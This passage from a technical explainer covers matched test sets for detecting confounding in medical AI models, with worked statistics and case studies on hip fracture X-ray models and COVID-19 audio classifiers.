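| Recent fall | Yes | No | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Scanner | A | A | 0 | A | 0 |
| Gower's distance | | | 0.235 | | 0.1 |

The procedure selects the 38-year-old because a forty-year age gap counts half as much as a mismatch in whether the patients had a fall. Researchers can prevent such matches by giving age more weight or setting a maximum age gap.

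Greedy matching also has no built-in limit on distance. A case from a hospital without controls gets a control from another hospital, and the size of the test set doesn't reveal the mismatch. The order matters too, since cases matched early get the best controls. Stuart reports that greedy matching does poorly when few controls are available for many cases. Optimal matching instead minimises the total distance over all pairs. It tends to select much the same controls but pair them better. The better pairing matters little for an ordinary AUC, which compares whole groups.

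### Propensity scores and calipers

A propensity score condenses all the matching variables into one number. Statisticians devised it for studies of treatments, where it is the probability that a person with a given background receives the treatment. Roh, Yum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the sampling effect of propensity score matching for reducing selection bias*, put the disease in place of the treatment:

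e(z) = P(y = 1 | z).

This is the same prediction that a confounder-only baseline makes. Among people with the same true propensity score, cases and controls have the same mix of confounders. Matching on the score proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts the disease from the confounders.
2. Convert each person's probability e to its logit, log(e/(1 − e)).
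3. Find the unused control whose logit is closest to the case's.
4. Keep the pair if the difference is within a set limit, the caliper. Otherwise drop the case.

Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means*, ran simulations to find the best caliper, the largest difference allowed between a case and its matched control. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* uses a common choice, 0.2 standard deviations of the logit. If the standard deviation is 1, a case with a probability of 0.60 (logit 0.41) can be matched to a control with a probability of 0.57 (logit 0.28), but not to one with a probability of 0.50 (logit 0). Roh and colleagues set no caliper, so every case kept its nearest control.

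Matching with a caliper reveals when a hospital has no controls. If the propensity model includes the hospital as a variable, that hospital's cases have scores close to 1. No control has a score within the caliper, so these cases drop out of the test set, and the AUC describes only the cases that remain.

The method can also fail when the model is too simple. In the earlier example, one group consists of old men and young women, and the other of old women and young men. A logistic regression that treats age and sex separately gives everybody a score of 0.5, so any control can match any case and the imbalance stays. Adding an interaction term between age and sex solves the problem.

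### Subsampling for a continuous confounder

Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, avoid both strata and pairs. Their method, confound-isolating cross-validation, removes people until the confounder carries almost no information about the outcome. It measures that information by the mutual information,

I(y; z) = E[log(p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)))],

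where E denotes the average over people. It is zero when y and z are independent. In the two-scanner example, with equal numbers of cases and controls, it is 0.19 in the random test set and 0 in the matched one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the distributions p(y, z), p(y) and p(z) by smoothing the data.
2. Calculate the ratio p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)) for each person.
3. Drop four people at random, favouring those with high ratios.
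4. Repeat until a fifth of the people remain. They are the test set.

Suppose half the people are cases, and 75-year-olds make up 3% of cases and 1% of controls, so 2% of everyone. The ratio is 1.5 for a 75-year-old case and 0.5 for a 75-year-old control, so the case is three times as likely to be dropped. Chyzhyk and colleagues tried the method on a continuous outcome, fluid intelligence, with age as the confounder. Their correlation was −0.67 among all 608 people, −0.17 halfway through and close to zero at the end.

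If y and z are too strongly associated, only a few people break the pattern, so every run produces much the same test set. Chyzhyk and colleagues therefore measured the overlap between runs. Their test sets shared 27% to 36% of their members, compared with an average of 20% for two random fifths of a dataset, and they judged this acceptable. Matching on several confounders at once is harder because estimating their joint distribution takes far more people, so they advise using the most influential one.

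The method discards cases as well as controls, so it doesn't suit a ladder with fixed cases. The original version also trains a new model on everyone outside the test set. To check an existing model, researchers would have to apply the method only to people held out from that model's training.

### Checking the balance

After matching, researchers need to confirm that the groups are alike. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, defines for a continuous variable as

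d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations among cases and controls. For a yes-or-no variable, proportions replace the means and p(1 − p) replaces each s². Some researchers treat a difference above 0.1 as a meaningful imbalance, though there is no consensus on the limit.

Two groups can have the same average age but different spreads, so comparing means is not enough. Stuart recommends also checking squares and combinations of variables. Another option is to train a new confounder-only baseline on part of the matched test set and test it on the rest, with both members of each pair in the same part. An AUC clearly above 0.5 would reveal an imbalance, including one in a combination of variables.

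Many researchers check balance with significance tests instead. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical papers and found that significance tests were the most common check, and that about a fifth of the papers reported no check. Statisticians widely discourage these tests. A difference can stop being significant merely because matching has discarded people. Stuart cites an example in which discarding controls at random seemed to improve the balance.

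The brain-scan data of Harvey and colleagues show that a significance test can fail to detect a large imbalance. In one comparison, 32 people with a genetic deletion had a mean age of 21.7 years, and their 32 matched controls had a mean age of 31.6. The standard deviations were about 20 years, so the standardised difference was 0.49, nearly five times the usual limit. Yet a t-test on these figures just misses significance at the 5% level. Badgeley and colleagues judged balance by counting significant associations, but their counts are comparable because their random test set was about as large as the matched ones.

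Standardised differences can be large by chance in small samples. Austin explains that if two independent groups of n people come from the same population, the standardised difference between them has a variance of about 2/n. In 95% of samples, it lies within ±0.52 for 28 people per group, ±0.20 for 200 and ±0.09 for 900. With 28 pairs, a variable that wasn't used for matching will therefore usually have a standardised difference beyond ±0.1 by chance.

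*Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small* found that sites with 4,000 people or fewer always failed the 0.1 rule when it was applied to the worst-balanced variable. The study used a more lenient test, which a site fails only if a difference is significantly greater than 0.1. That test is reasonable for judging whether the matching method works, but it is too lenient for checking a diagnostic model, because an imbalance that arose by chance can change the AUC as much as any other.

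### Missing metadata

Records are rarely complete. Badgeley and colleagues had no department recorded for about a third of their images. They treated "missing" as its own category, estimated missing body mass index values from the other variables, and filled other numerical gaps with the median.

Each of these choices can leave residual confounding. Two people whose department is "missing" count as a match, even if one came from a ward and the other from an outpatient clinic. Stuart similarly notes that, with propensity scores, adding indicators for missing data balances the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, but not the missing values themselves. Multiple imputation, a more thorough approach, fills the gaps several times with different plausible values. Researchers then match and calculate the AUC in each completed dataset and combine the results.

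### How many pairs are enough

Matching often leaves a small test set, and its AUC is correspondingly uncertain. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives an approximate standard error for an AUC of A with n₁ cases and n₀ controls:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the chance that two random cases both outscore one random control, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the chance that one random case outscores two random controls. At an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643.

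| Matched pairs | Standard error | 95% interval | Smallest significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.066 | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.03 |

The last column assumes two independent test sets of the same size, with AUCs near 0.75. Even a true fall in AUC of the size listed there would reach significance only about half the time. Purkayastha had 28 pairs left after matching on age and sex, enough to detect only a very large fall.

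Adding controls reduces the standard error, but only to a limit. With 28 cases, going from one control per case to four lowers it from 0.066 to 0.057, and no number of controls can bring it below 0.054. Extra controls may also be worse matches, because the closest ones are chosen first.

When selection involves chance, researchers can repeat the matching and average the AUCs. Roh and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten random seeds, after finding that further repeats changed little. Averaging reduces the random variation from selecting among the available people, but not the variation from which people the hospital happened to treat. The standard error therefore doesn't shrink by the square root of the number of repeats, as it would if each repeat used new patients.

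### Comparing the AUCs

Badgeley and colleagues compared AUCs with the DeLong test, which estimates each AUC's variance from how individual cases rank among the controls and how individual controls rank among the cases. The paired version compares two models on the same people. The researchers used the unpaired version to compare one model on different test sets.

The rungs of a ladder share their cases, but the unpaired version of the test assumes that the test sets have nobody in common. Easy cases raise the AUC on every rung, so part of the uncertainty cancels when researchers subtract one AUC from another. The unpaired test ignores this and tends to miss real drops in AUC. With 200 pairs and AUCs near 0.75, it gives a standard error of about 0.034 for the difference, but the true figure could be as low as 0.019 if the cases' contribution cancelled completely.

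Including several images of the same patient can cause the opposite error, making a chance difference appear significant. Standard versions of the test treat every image as independent, but two X-rays of one hip will usually get similar scores. Badgeley and colleagues' random test set had 416 images from 275 patients, and their fully matched one had 411 images from 186 patients, or about 2.2 per patient. If the scores of a patient's images had a correlation of 0.8, the variance would be roughly 1 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.96 times as large as it would be for independent images. The 411 images would then carry about as much information as 210 independent ones.

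Researchers can avoid the problem by using one image per patient or by averaging each patient's scores, as Purkayastha did with voice recordings. They can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's images together, and recalculates the difference between the AUCs. If each draw uses the same cases in both test sets, the bootstrap also accounts for the shared cases.

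### Testing a fixed model or training a new one

Matching the test set does not change the model, whereas matching the training data, as Roh and colleagues did, produces a different one. Retraining on matched data can help show whether the input contains a usable sign of the disease once the confounder no longer predicts it. The two methods can give different results, because the original model may have learned to recognise the scanner when that was easier, even though the images also show the disease clearly enough for a retrained model to find it.

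Purkayastha rescored an existing voice model on people aged 60 to 80, then trained a new one on that age group only. A retrained model has fewer examples to learn from, which alone may lower its AUC. Training another model on a random subset of the original data, with the same size and number of cases, would show how much of the drop is due to having less data.

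## Hospital archive evidence: the hip fracture study

The best-known use of a matched test set in medical imaging is the hip fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues. Their model had an AUC of 0.77 on a random test set. When the controls were matched to the cases by symptoms and by how the hospital had handled them, its AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. A second hip fracture model, from Adelaide, Australia, kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of test.

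### The archive and the model

Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, which Mount Sinai had taken between 2008 and 2016 on 12 machines from four manufacturers. Only 779 images, about 3%, had a fracture label. They kept a quarter of the images for testing, with no patient in both the training and test sets, which left 572 fracture images for training and 207 for testing.

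Their model turned an X-ray into a probability in three steps:

1. Shrink the image to 299 × 299 pixels and pass it through Inception-v3, a network already trained on everyday photographs. The output is 2,048 numbers that describe visual features.
2. Condense these into ten principal components, the ten uncorrelated directions in which the X-rays vary most.
3. Combine the ten components in a logistic regression that predicts fracture.

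Only the third step used the fracture labels. The network kept the weights from its training on photographs, so it was never trained to recognize hip fractures.

The researchers then used the ten image components to predict each of the 19 patient and hospital variables instead of fracture. They reduced every variable to two values, so predicting the scanner model meant telling the two most common machines apart. The components predicted all 19 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, compared with 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.81) for fracture. An order's urgency is not itself visible in an X-ray, so the components presumably reflected the kinds of patients, machines and departments that go with urgent orders.

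### Predicting fractures without the X-ray

Badgeley and colleagues also built confounder-only baselines from information available to the hospital when it took the X-ray, and compared them with models that included the image.

| Information used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Hospital variables | 0.89 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
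| Patient and hospital variables | 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| Image, patient and hospital variables | 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.93 |

The hospital variables alone predicted fracture far better than the image did. They held more than enough information to account for the image model's AUC of 0.78, although this does not prove that the model used them. Without detecting any fractures, a model could reach that AUC by recovering only part of this information from the pixels.

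It is less clear whether the image held any other information. Adding the image to the hospital variables brought no improvement (p = 0.97). Adding it to both the patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91, and in the preprint by Badgeley and colleagues the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.14 to 0.40. These results are hard to reconcile. A model using both sets of variables also did slightly worse than one using the hospital variables alone, although extra information should not make a well-fitted model worse.

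The rise to 0.91 suggests that the ten components contained information about fracture that the recorded variables lacked. This information may have come from a sign in the bone or from a poorly recorded confounder, such as the department, which was missing for a third of the images. Training set the image-only model's weights on these components to use whatever predicted fracture in this archive, and different weights might have brought out a clinical sign. Retraining the model on matched images would have tested this, but the researchers matched only the test data.

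### Four sets of controls

The main experiment used the same 207 fracture images in each test set and changed the controls. The preprint gives the number of cases and controls that the model flagged. The researchers picked the best threshold for each test set separately, but the four thresholds were nearly the same, between 0.029 and 0.033.

| Controls | AUC | 95% interval | Cases flagged | Controls flagged |
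|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.81 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.58 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The model detected about three quarters of the fractures in every test set because the cases were the same in each. Its false positive rate rose from 23% with random controls to 63% with controls matched to the cases on every recorded variable.

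Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the confounding. It raised the test set's mean age from 67 to 75, but the AUC hardly changed (p = 0.65), so a developer who stopped there could have reported that the model did not depend on confounders. Badgeley and colleagues note that most imaging studies balance cases and controls at random and that the exceptions have matched on demographics, probably because hospitals record age and sex more reliably than anything else. At Mount Sinai, controls matched on age and sex could still come from a different machine or department than the cases, and the images showed those differences most clearly.

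The next test set was also matched on body mass index, pain and falls, and the AUC dropped by 0.09. The whole drop can't be attributed to those three variables alone, because matching on them also balanced the two main scanners between cases and controls. Matching in the last test set removed most of the model's remaining performance above chance.

### What the fall to 0.52 shows

Badgeley and colleagues concluded that their model predicted fracture from the variables associated with it, not from the fracture itself. This conclusion is convincing for their own model, largely because of how they built it.

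Principal components keep whatever varies most between images, whether or not it has to do with disease. Suppose that a yes-or-no characteristic applies to a share p of the images and shifts one of the network's features by δ. It then adds

p(1 − p)δ²

to the variance of that feature. A scanner that took half the images adds 0.25δ², while a fracture present in 3% of them adds 0.029δ². Even if a fracture changed the features as much as a change of scanner did, it would contribute about a ninth as much variance. In practice it must change them far less, since a fracture line covers a small part of the picture and a scanner affects all of it.

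The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten components, and it explained 59% of the variance of the first. Together the ten kept 68% of the variation in the network's features, so any trace of the fracture in the other 32% was unavailable to the AI model. Shrinking the image had already removed much of the detail, because reducing an X-ray of 3,000 × 3,000 pixels to 299 × 299 merges about a hundred pixels into one.

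So the logistic regression, trained on 572 fractures, relied on ten numbers that mostly described the machine. This result applies to this model and is little evidence about deep learning in general. The researchers explain that they simplified the training to compare many models quickly, not to build the best one. They also suggest that the small number of fractures may have contributed to the model's reliance on confounders.

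Given what the model's components measured, reliance on confounders is much the likelier explanation for its results on the matched controls. Some of these controls were probably harder to classify, as in the earlier example of scarred lungs, since older patients who have fallen may have arthritis or old injuries. But for that to explain the results, the model would have had to find signs resembling a fracture in nearly two thirds of people without one.

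Overmatching is a concern because some of the matching variables are partly effects of the fracture. A fall comes before the fracture and often causes it, but pain is an effect. Even so, pain was less common among patients with fractures in this archive. The researchers had searched for words in the stated reason for the X-ray, where a doctor may well write "fall" and leave out the pain. Order priority may also be partly an effect, because a doctor who sees a shortened, twisted leg will want the X-ray quickly. Matching on priority therefore favours controls who looked as if they had a fracture. But even closely matched controls had no fracture line, so a model that detected the line should have kept much of its AUC.

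Wrong labels don't explain the drop either. A program inferred the fractures from radiologists' reports, counting a fracture anywhere in the image and treating reports that didn't mention one as negative. The radiologist had often seen several images, so some of those labelled as fractures may not have shown one. Because fractures were rare, misreading just 1% of the reports without one as positive would make about 230 of the 779 labelled fractures false. Wrong labels make a real sign harder to learn during training, and they also limit the score a detector can reach. Suppose that three in ten labelled fractures weren't visible in the image. Even a perfect detector would then reach an AUC of only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, but it would score about the same on the random and matched test sets.

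If anything, the imputed metadata would have raised the model's performance, since residual confounding usually helps a confounded model. Its performance still fell to 0.52.

The figure of 0.52 is less certain than its interval indicates, because the 411 images in the fully matched test set came from only 186 patients. X-rays of the same patient share almost all their metadata, so a patient who resembles a case in one image is likely to supply several controls. If the scores for a patient's images had a correlation of 0.8, as assumed earlier, the interval would widen to roughly 0.44 to 0.60, but the fall from 0.77 would still be far larger than chance could explain.

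The researchers also used the ordinary AUC, without comparing cases and controls within strata, so noise from the confounders could mask some signal. If scores are normally distributed and confounders account for four fifths of their variation among the controls, a matched AUC of 0.52 corresponds to a within-stratum AUC of about 0.54, and one of 0.60 to about 0.71. The model clearly got most of its performance from the confounders, but it may still have a weak ability to detect fractures.

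### The Adelaide model

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a hip fracture model with much better reported performance. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) had reported an AUC of 0.994 for the model, which was trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. In the reanalysis, its AUC was 0.99 on both the random test set (0.99 to 1.00) and the fully matched one (0.98 to 1.00), with no statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.14).

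The two models had little in common besides the diagnosis:

| | Mount Sinai | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the X-ray used | Whole image | Crop around the neck of the femur |
| Input size in pixels | 299 × 299 | 1024 × 1024 |
| What the X-rays trained | Final logistic regression | Network of 172 layers |
| Source of labels | Program reading reports | Reports and surgical records, partly checked by a radiologist |
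| Fractures in training data | 572 | About 4,900 |
| Test patients | Emergency, wards and outpatients | Emergency only |

Cropping removes the lettering and markers that hospitals put at the edges of an image, but it cannot remove a scanner's effect on contrast or sharpness, which also changes how the bone looks. To reduce some of this effect, Gale and colleagues varied the images during training by matching their brightness distributions to one another. They added this step because pixel values still differed after processing. It makes brightness a less reliable clue for the model.

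Higher resolution helped. Gale and colleagues also tried pretrained networks that needed smaller images, and these scored 0.035 lower on the validation data. If resolution mattered about as much at Mount Sinai, most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.99 had other causes. This estimate is rough because the pretrained networks also benefited from Adelaide's labels and presumably from the cropped images.

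The labels were unusually accurate. Combining surgical records with radiology reports made them about 95% accurate. Gale and colleagues then trained a network on them, had a radiologist review the cases where the network disagreed with the label, and repeated the process. This raised label accuracy above 99.9%, though the radiologist reviewed only 7.4% of the dataset. The better labels and more than eight times as many fractures gave the network a far better chance of learning the clinical sign. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

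A less flattering explanation is that the test was too weak to expose a confounder. Adelaide's records had fewer variables to match on than Mount Sinai's, and those variables were less strongly associated with fracture. The records may not have included the scanner at all. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), which evaluated the Adelaide model again, states that its dataset did not include the exact scanner models or imaging settings. A "fully matched" test set in Adelaide was therefore probably less demanding than one in New York. However, all the test images came from the emergency department, which had already removed differences between departments.

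Other evidence makes it unlikely that the Adelaide model relied heavily on a hidden confounder. At Mount Sinai, where the associations were stronger, combining the image with all the recorded variables gave an AUC of only 0.91. An unrecorded variable in Adelaide would have had to separate fractures from normal hips almost perfectly to produce an AUC of 0.99. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the AUC was 0.993 below age 40, 1.000 from 40 to 60, 0.999 from 61 to 80, and 0.988 above 80. Because the AUC was this high within each broad age band, age can explain little of the model's performance.

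They then tested the model at Stanford, without retraining it, on 40 fractures and 41 normal hips, and the AUC was 0.980 (0.931 to 1.000). A cue specific to Adelaide's machines should not have helped the model there. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the model detected 75.0% of the fractures, down from 95.5%. To detect 97.4%, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. Something about the Stanford images or patients had lowered the scores. A shift that affects cases and controls alike doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the AUC. The same is true in a matched test set, so a model can do well on one even if its threshold will fail at the next hospital.

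The Adelaide model had other faults that neither matching nor the external test would reveal. It made errors on 2.5% of a set of 400 hips, but on three of the six with abnormal bone, for example from Paget's disease. It also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would easily have seen.

The Adelaide reanalysis is the closest thing to a replication, though Gale and Oakden-Rayner worked on both hip projects. Outsiders can't rerun the Mount Sinai analysis because the images contain protected health information. The code is public, as *Deep Learning Hip Fracture (using Confounders)*, so another hospital could apply it to its own archive. When Badgeley and colleagues wrote, the largest public collections of medical images couldn't be used for this analysis because they lacked both scanner settings and hospital variables.

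Later work on knee X-rays is consistent with the Mount Sinai result, though it did not repeat the test. According to Dartmouth Health, its researchers found that models often relied on differences in equipment and on markers of the clinical site. Efforts to remove these cues were only marginally successful because the models learned other hidden patterns instead, and one model could learn the year an X-ray was taken. Badgeley and colleagues had also predicted the year from hip X-rays, though only moderately well (R² = 0.39).

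### Counting the same evidence twice

Badgeley and colleagues wanted to know what a confounded model would do to a doctor's judgement. No doctors took part. They simulated one with naive Bayes, a rule that treats every piece of evidence as independent. With s for the image model's score and z for what the doctor knows about the patient, it calculates

odds of fracture = prior odds × [P(s | fracture) / P(s | no fracture)] × [P(z | fracture) / P(z | no fracture)].

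Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if s and z are independent both among people with fractures and among people without them. If the model has inferred z from the image, the doctor counts z twice, like the radiologist who tripled the odds for age a second time.

This makes some probabilities too high or too low, and it can also rank patients incorrectly. For example, suppose two patients come from a population where 3% have a fracture. An urgent order multiplies the odds of a fracture by 4, and a faint sign in the bone multiplies them by 8.

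| | Urgent order, no sign in the bone | Routine order, faint sign in the bone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 11% | 20% |
| Probability if urgency counts twice | 33% | 20% |

The patient with the sign should come first. After double counting, the patient with the urgent order does.

In the simulation, the damage was small but statistically significant. Patient variables alone gave an AUC of 0.79. The simulated doctor, who added the image model's score to them, reached 0.84, while a model trained on the image and the patient variables together reached 0.86 (p = 0.01 for the difference). When the hospital variables were also included, the AUCs were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91 (p = 0.004). The doctor therefore did better with the confounded model than without it, but not as well as the jointly trained model, which could account for the information that the image and the other variables share.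 AUC measures only how well patients are ranked by risk, so it would miss much of the harm in the example above, where an 11% risk appears as 33%.

The assumption that doctors treat the evidence as independent was a guess in 2019, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) have since found support for it in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, although they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In the model of belief that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own information. The overlap probably came mostly from the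 X-ray, which both the radiologist and the AI used. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a model that had inferred the patient's history from the image.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when the harm from this mistake outweighs the benefit of AI advice. In its model, the net benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The result depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When the overlap is small, advice helps even someone who ignores the dependence. When it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a strong AI improves them. When it is large, advising the person is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide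 alone once it is strong enough.

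## Detecting COVID-19 from voice and cough recordings: a planned study

Badgeley and colleagues matched images that the hospital had already collected while treating patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK government commissioned a new dataset to test whether AI could detect the infection from recordings of coughs or voices. The researchers included the matched test sets in their analysis plan in advance. Their best model had an AUC of 0.85 on a random test set and 0.62 on a matched one.

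### The claims and the recordings

An app that detected COVID-19 from a recording would have been cheaper and faster than a swab test. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) counted 93 papers published by July 2022 that reported evidence for such a method. The AUC or a similar score was above 0.75 in 75 of them and above 0.90 in 44.

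Some of these results had obvious weaknesses. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) discusses a model that reportedly detected every infected person without symptoms, in a dataset where most participants had self-reported their infection status. Another team took its controls from countries with few infections, so its model could have performed better by recognising the speakers' native language.

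The UK Health Security Agency collected the new dataset to check such claims independently. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers recorded themselves on their own phones and computers. Each volunteer read aloud a sentence about afternoon tea, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and then coughed three times in a row. They also listed their symptoms, and the agency linked their answers to the result of a recent swab test. After removing incomplete and unreliable records, Coppock and colleagues had 67,842 people with results from PCR, the standard laboratory test for the virus, of whom 23,514 were positive.

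The volunteers came through two channels. REACT-1 was a survey that sent swabs to a random sample of people in England, few of whom were infected. NHS Test and Trace was the public testing service, for people who had symptoms, had been near an infected person or had tested positive on a rapid test. To get enough cases, the study at first invited mainly Test and Trace users with a positive result. Pigoli and colleagues give the numbers up to 29 November 2021:

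| Recruitment channel | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

On these figures, anyone who knew only a volunteer's recruitment channel could predict infection with an AUC of 0.97.

### How recruitment tied symptoms to infection

A recording can reveal a cough or a blocked nose, though not how the person was recruited. In the study, 96% of cases and 27% of controls had symptoms, and the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66. Coppock and colleagues compare this with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected, 65% of cases and 20% of controls have symptoms, and the correlation is 0.15.

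Part of the association is causal, since COVID-19 makes people cough. Coppock and colleagues trace another part to enrolment:

infection → enrolment ← symptoms.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Infection affected who enrolled, because the study mainly invited Test and Trace users who had tested positive.
2. Symptoms affected who enrolled, because they were a common reason for taking a test.
3. The dataset contains only people who enrolled.
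4. Among those people, infection and symptoms go together more often than they do in the population.

Enrolment is a collider, a variable that two other variables both affect. Analysing only people who share a value of a collider can create an association between its causes, even if neither affects the other.

For example, hay fever might give 20% of people a cough, whether or not they are infected. Infected people with this cough might have a 50% chance of enrolling, because the cough leads them to get tested, while everyone else has a 10% chance. The cough would then be present in 56% of enrolled cases but only 20% of enrolled controls. A model that detected only the cough would have an AUC of 0.68, even though the cough is unrelated to infection in the population.

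The size of the distortion depends on the chance of enrolment, e, in each of the four groups:

odds ratio among the enrolled = odds ratio in the population × [e(case, symptoms) × e(control, no symptoms)] / [e(case, no symptoms) × e(control, symptoms)].

The odds ratio here is the odds of having symptoms among cases divided by the odds among controls. In the hay fever example it rises from 1 to 5. It would stay at 1 if symptoms multiplied the chance of enrolling by the same amount for cases and controls.

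The odds ratio also allows a fairer comparison between the study and the illustrative population because, unlike a correlation, it does not depend on how common the disease is. If 35% of the illustrative population were infected, as in the study, its correlation would be 0.45 even without selection by symptoms. The odds ratio is about 7 in the illustrative population and about 70 in the study, so selective enrolment would have increased it roughly tenfold.

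Enrolment can make infection correlate with other traits in the same way. Pigoli and colleagues found that the median age was 12 years lower among cases than among controls. They suggest several possible reasons, including higher vaccination rates among older people.

### The planned test sets

Coppock and colleagues included equal numbers of cases and controls in each stratum. People in the same stratum shared a recruitment channel, a ten-year age band, a gender and the answers to six yes-or-no questions: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and any symptom at all. This gave 907 cases and 907 controls.

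The matched test set was small because few people with symptoms and a negative result had joined through Test and Trace. Pigoli and colleagues recommend watching for such gaps during recruitment, when researchers can still invite more people from underrepresented groups. After recruitment ends, researchers can only match by discarding the surplus, which in this study meant discarding three quarters of the available cases.

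Matching also changed what the test measured. In the matched test set, 93% of people had symptoms, so the model mostly had to tell COVID-19 from other illnesses with similar symptoms, which is harder than telling sick people from healthy ones.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on each kind of recording. The highest scores came from the spoken sentence, and the model they used for their main results was a transformer that had already learned general features of sound from more than two million clips. The 2023 preprint by Coppock and colleagues gives its AUC on all five test sets:

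| Test set | Cases | Controls | AUC, sentence | AUC, three coughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,514 | 6,663 | 0.846 | 0.809 |
| Held-out groups | 3,820 | 7,301 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Later dates | 10,315 | 20,509 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| Matched | 907 | 907 | 0.619 | 0.577 |
| Matched, later dates | 2,098 | 2,098 | 0.621 | 0.569 |

The 95% interval for the sentence was 0.838 to 0.854 on the random test set and 0.594 to 0.644 on the matched one, so chance cannot explain the gap. However, the random test set result came from a separate model trained on 57,665 people, while the other four results came from one model trained on 25,897 people. The cleanest comparison is therefore between 0.800 and 0.619, because both come from the same model and the matched people are a subset of the held-out groups.

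The researchers also trained a model on matched data, so that detecting the matched symptoms would not help it. Its AUC was 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the later matched one, about the same as before. The original model had apparently not missed a strong sign of infection by relying on an easier cue. The matched training set was only a fifth as large as the original, so a model might still learn a weaker sign from more examples.

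Noise from the confounders can lower a matched AUC, as in the scanner examples. Coppock and colleagues also calculated the AUC within each of the 88 largest strata of the two matched test sets. The 95% intervals included 0.62 in 84 of them, about as many as expected if the true AUC were 0.62 in every stratum. The smallest of these strata had only about ten cases and ten controls, which gives an interval of roughly ±0.25, so the true AUC could still vary somewhat between strata. But there is no indication that the model would have performed much better without the noise.

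### Why other difficult test sets gave high scores

Pigoli and colleagues designed the test set of held-out groups to be hard. They filled it with people whose first language, ethnic group or home district was missing from the training data, and added combinations that were rare in the dataset, such as older cases, younger controls and cases without symptoms. The test set of later dates contained only people who joined after 29 November 2021, when the Omicron variant was about to spread. The AUC was 0.80 or higher on both test sets.

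These test sets changed who the people were and when they made their recordings, but most cases still had symptoms and most controls did not. A model that learned to detect a cough could therefore still do well on recordings from people with an unfamiliar accent or a new variant. The researchers put all 962 Test and Trace controls into the test set of held-out groups, but these were only 13% of its controls.

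Pigoli and colleagues also trained a confounder-only baseline, a logistic regression that used the volunteers' metadata and no audio. They compared it with a simple audio model on an early version of the splits, with 984 matched pairs:

| Model | Random | Held-out groups | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Audio only | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The baseline's AUC of 0.89 on the held-out groups shows how much confounding remained in that test set. A developer without a matched test set could have discovered the problem from this number alone.

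Moving every Test and Trace control into the test set left none in the training data, so recruitment channel separated training cases from controls almost perfectly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*, calculated that recruitment channel alone predicts infection with an AUC of 0.997 in this training set and 0.50 after matching.

### What the remaining 0.62 could be

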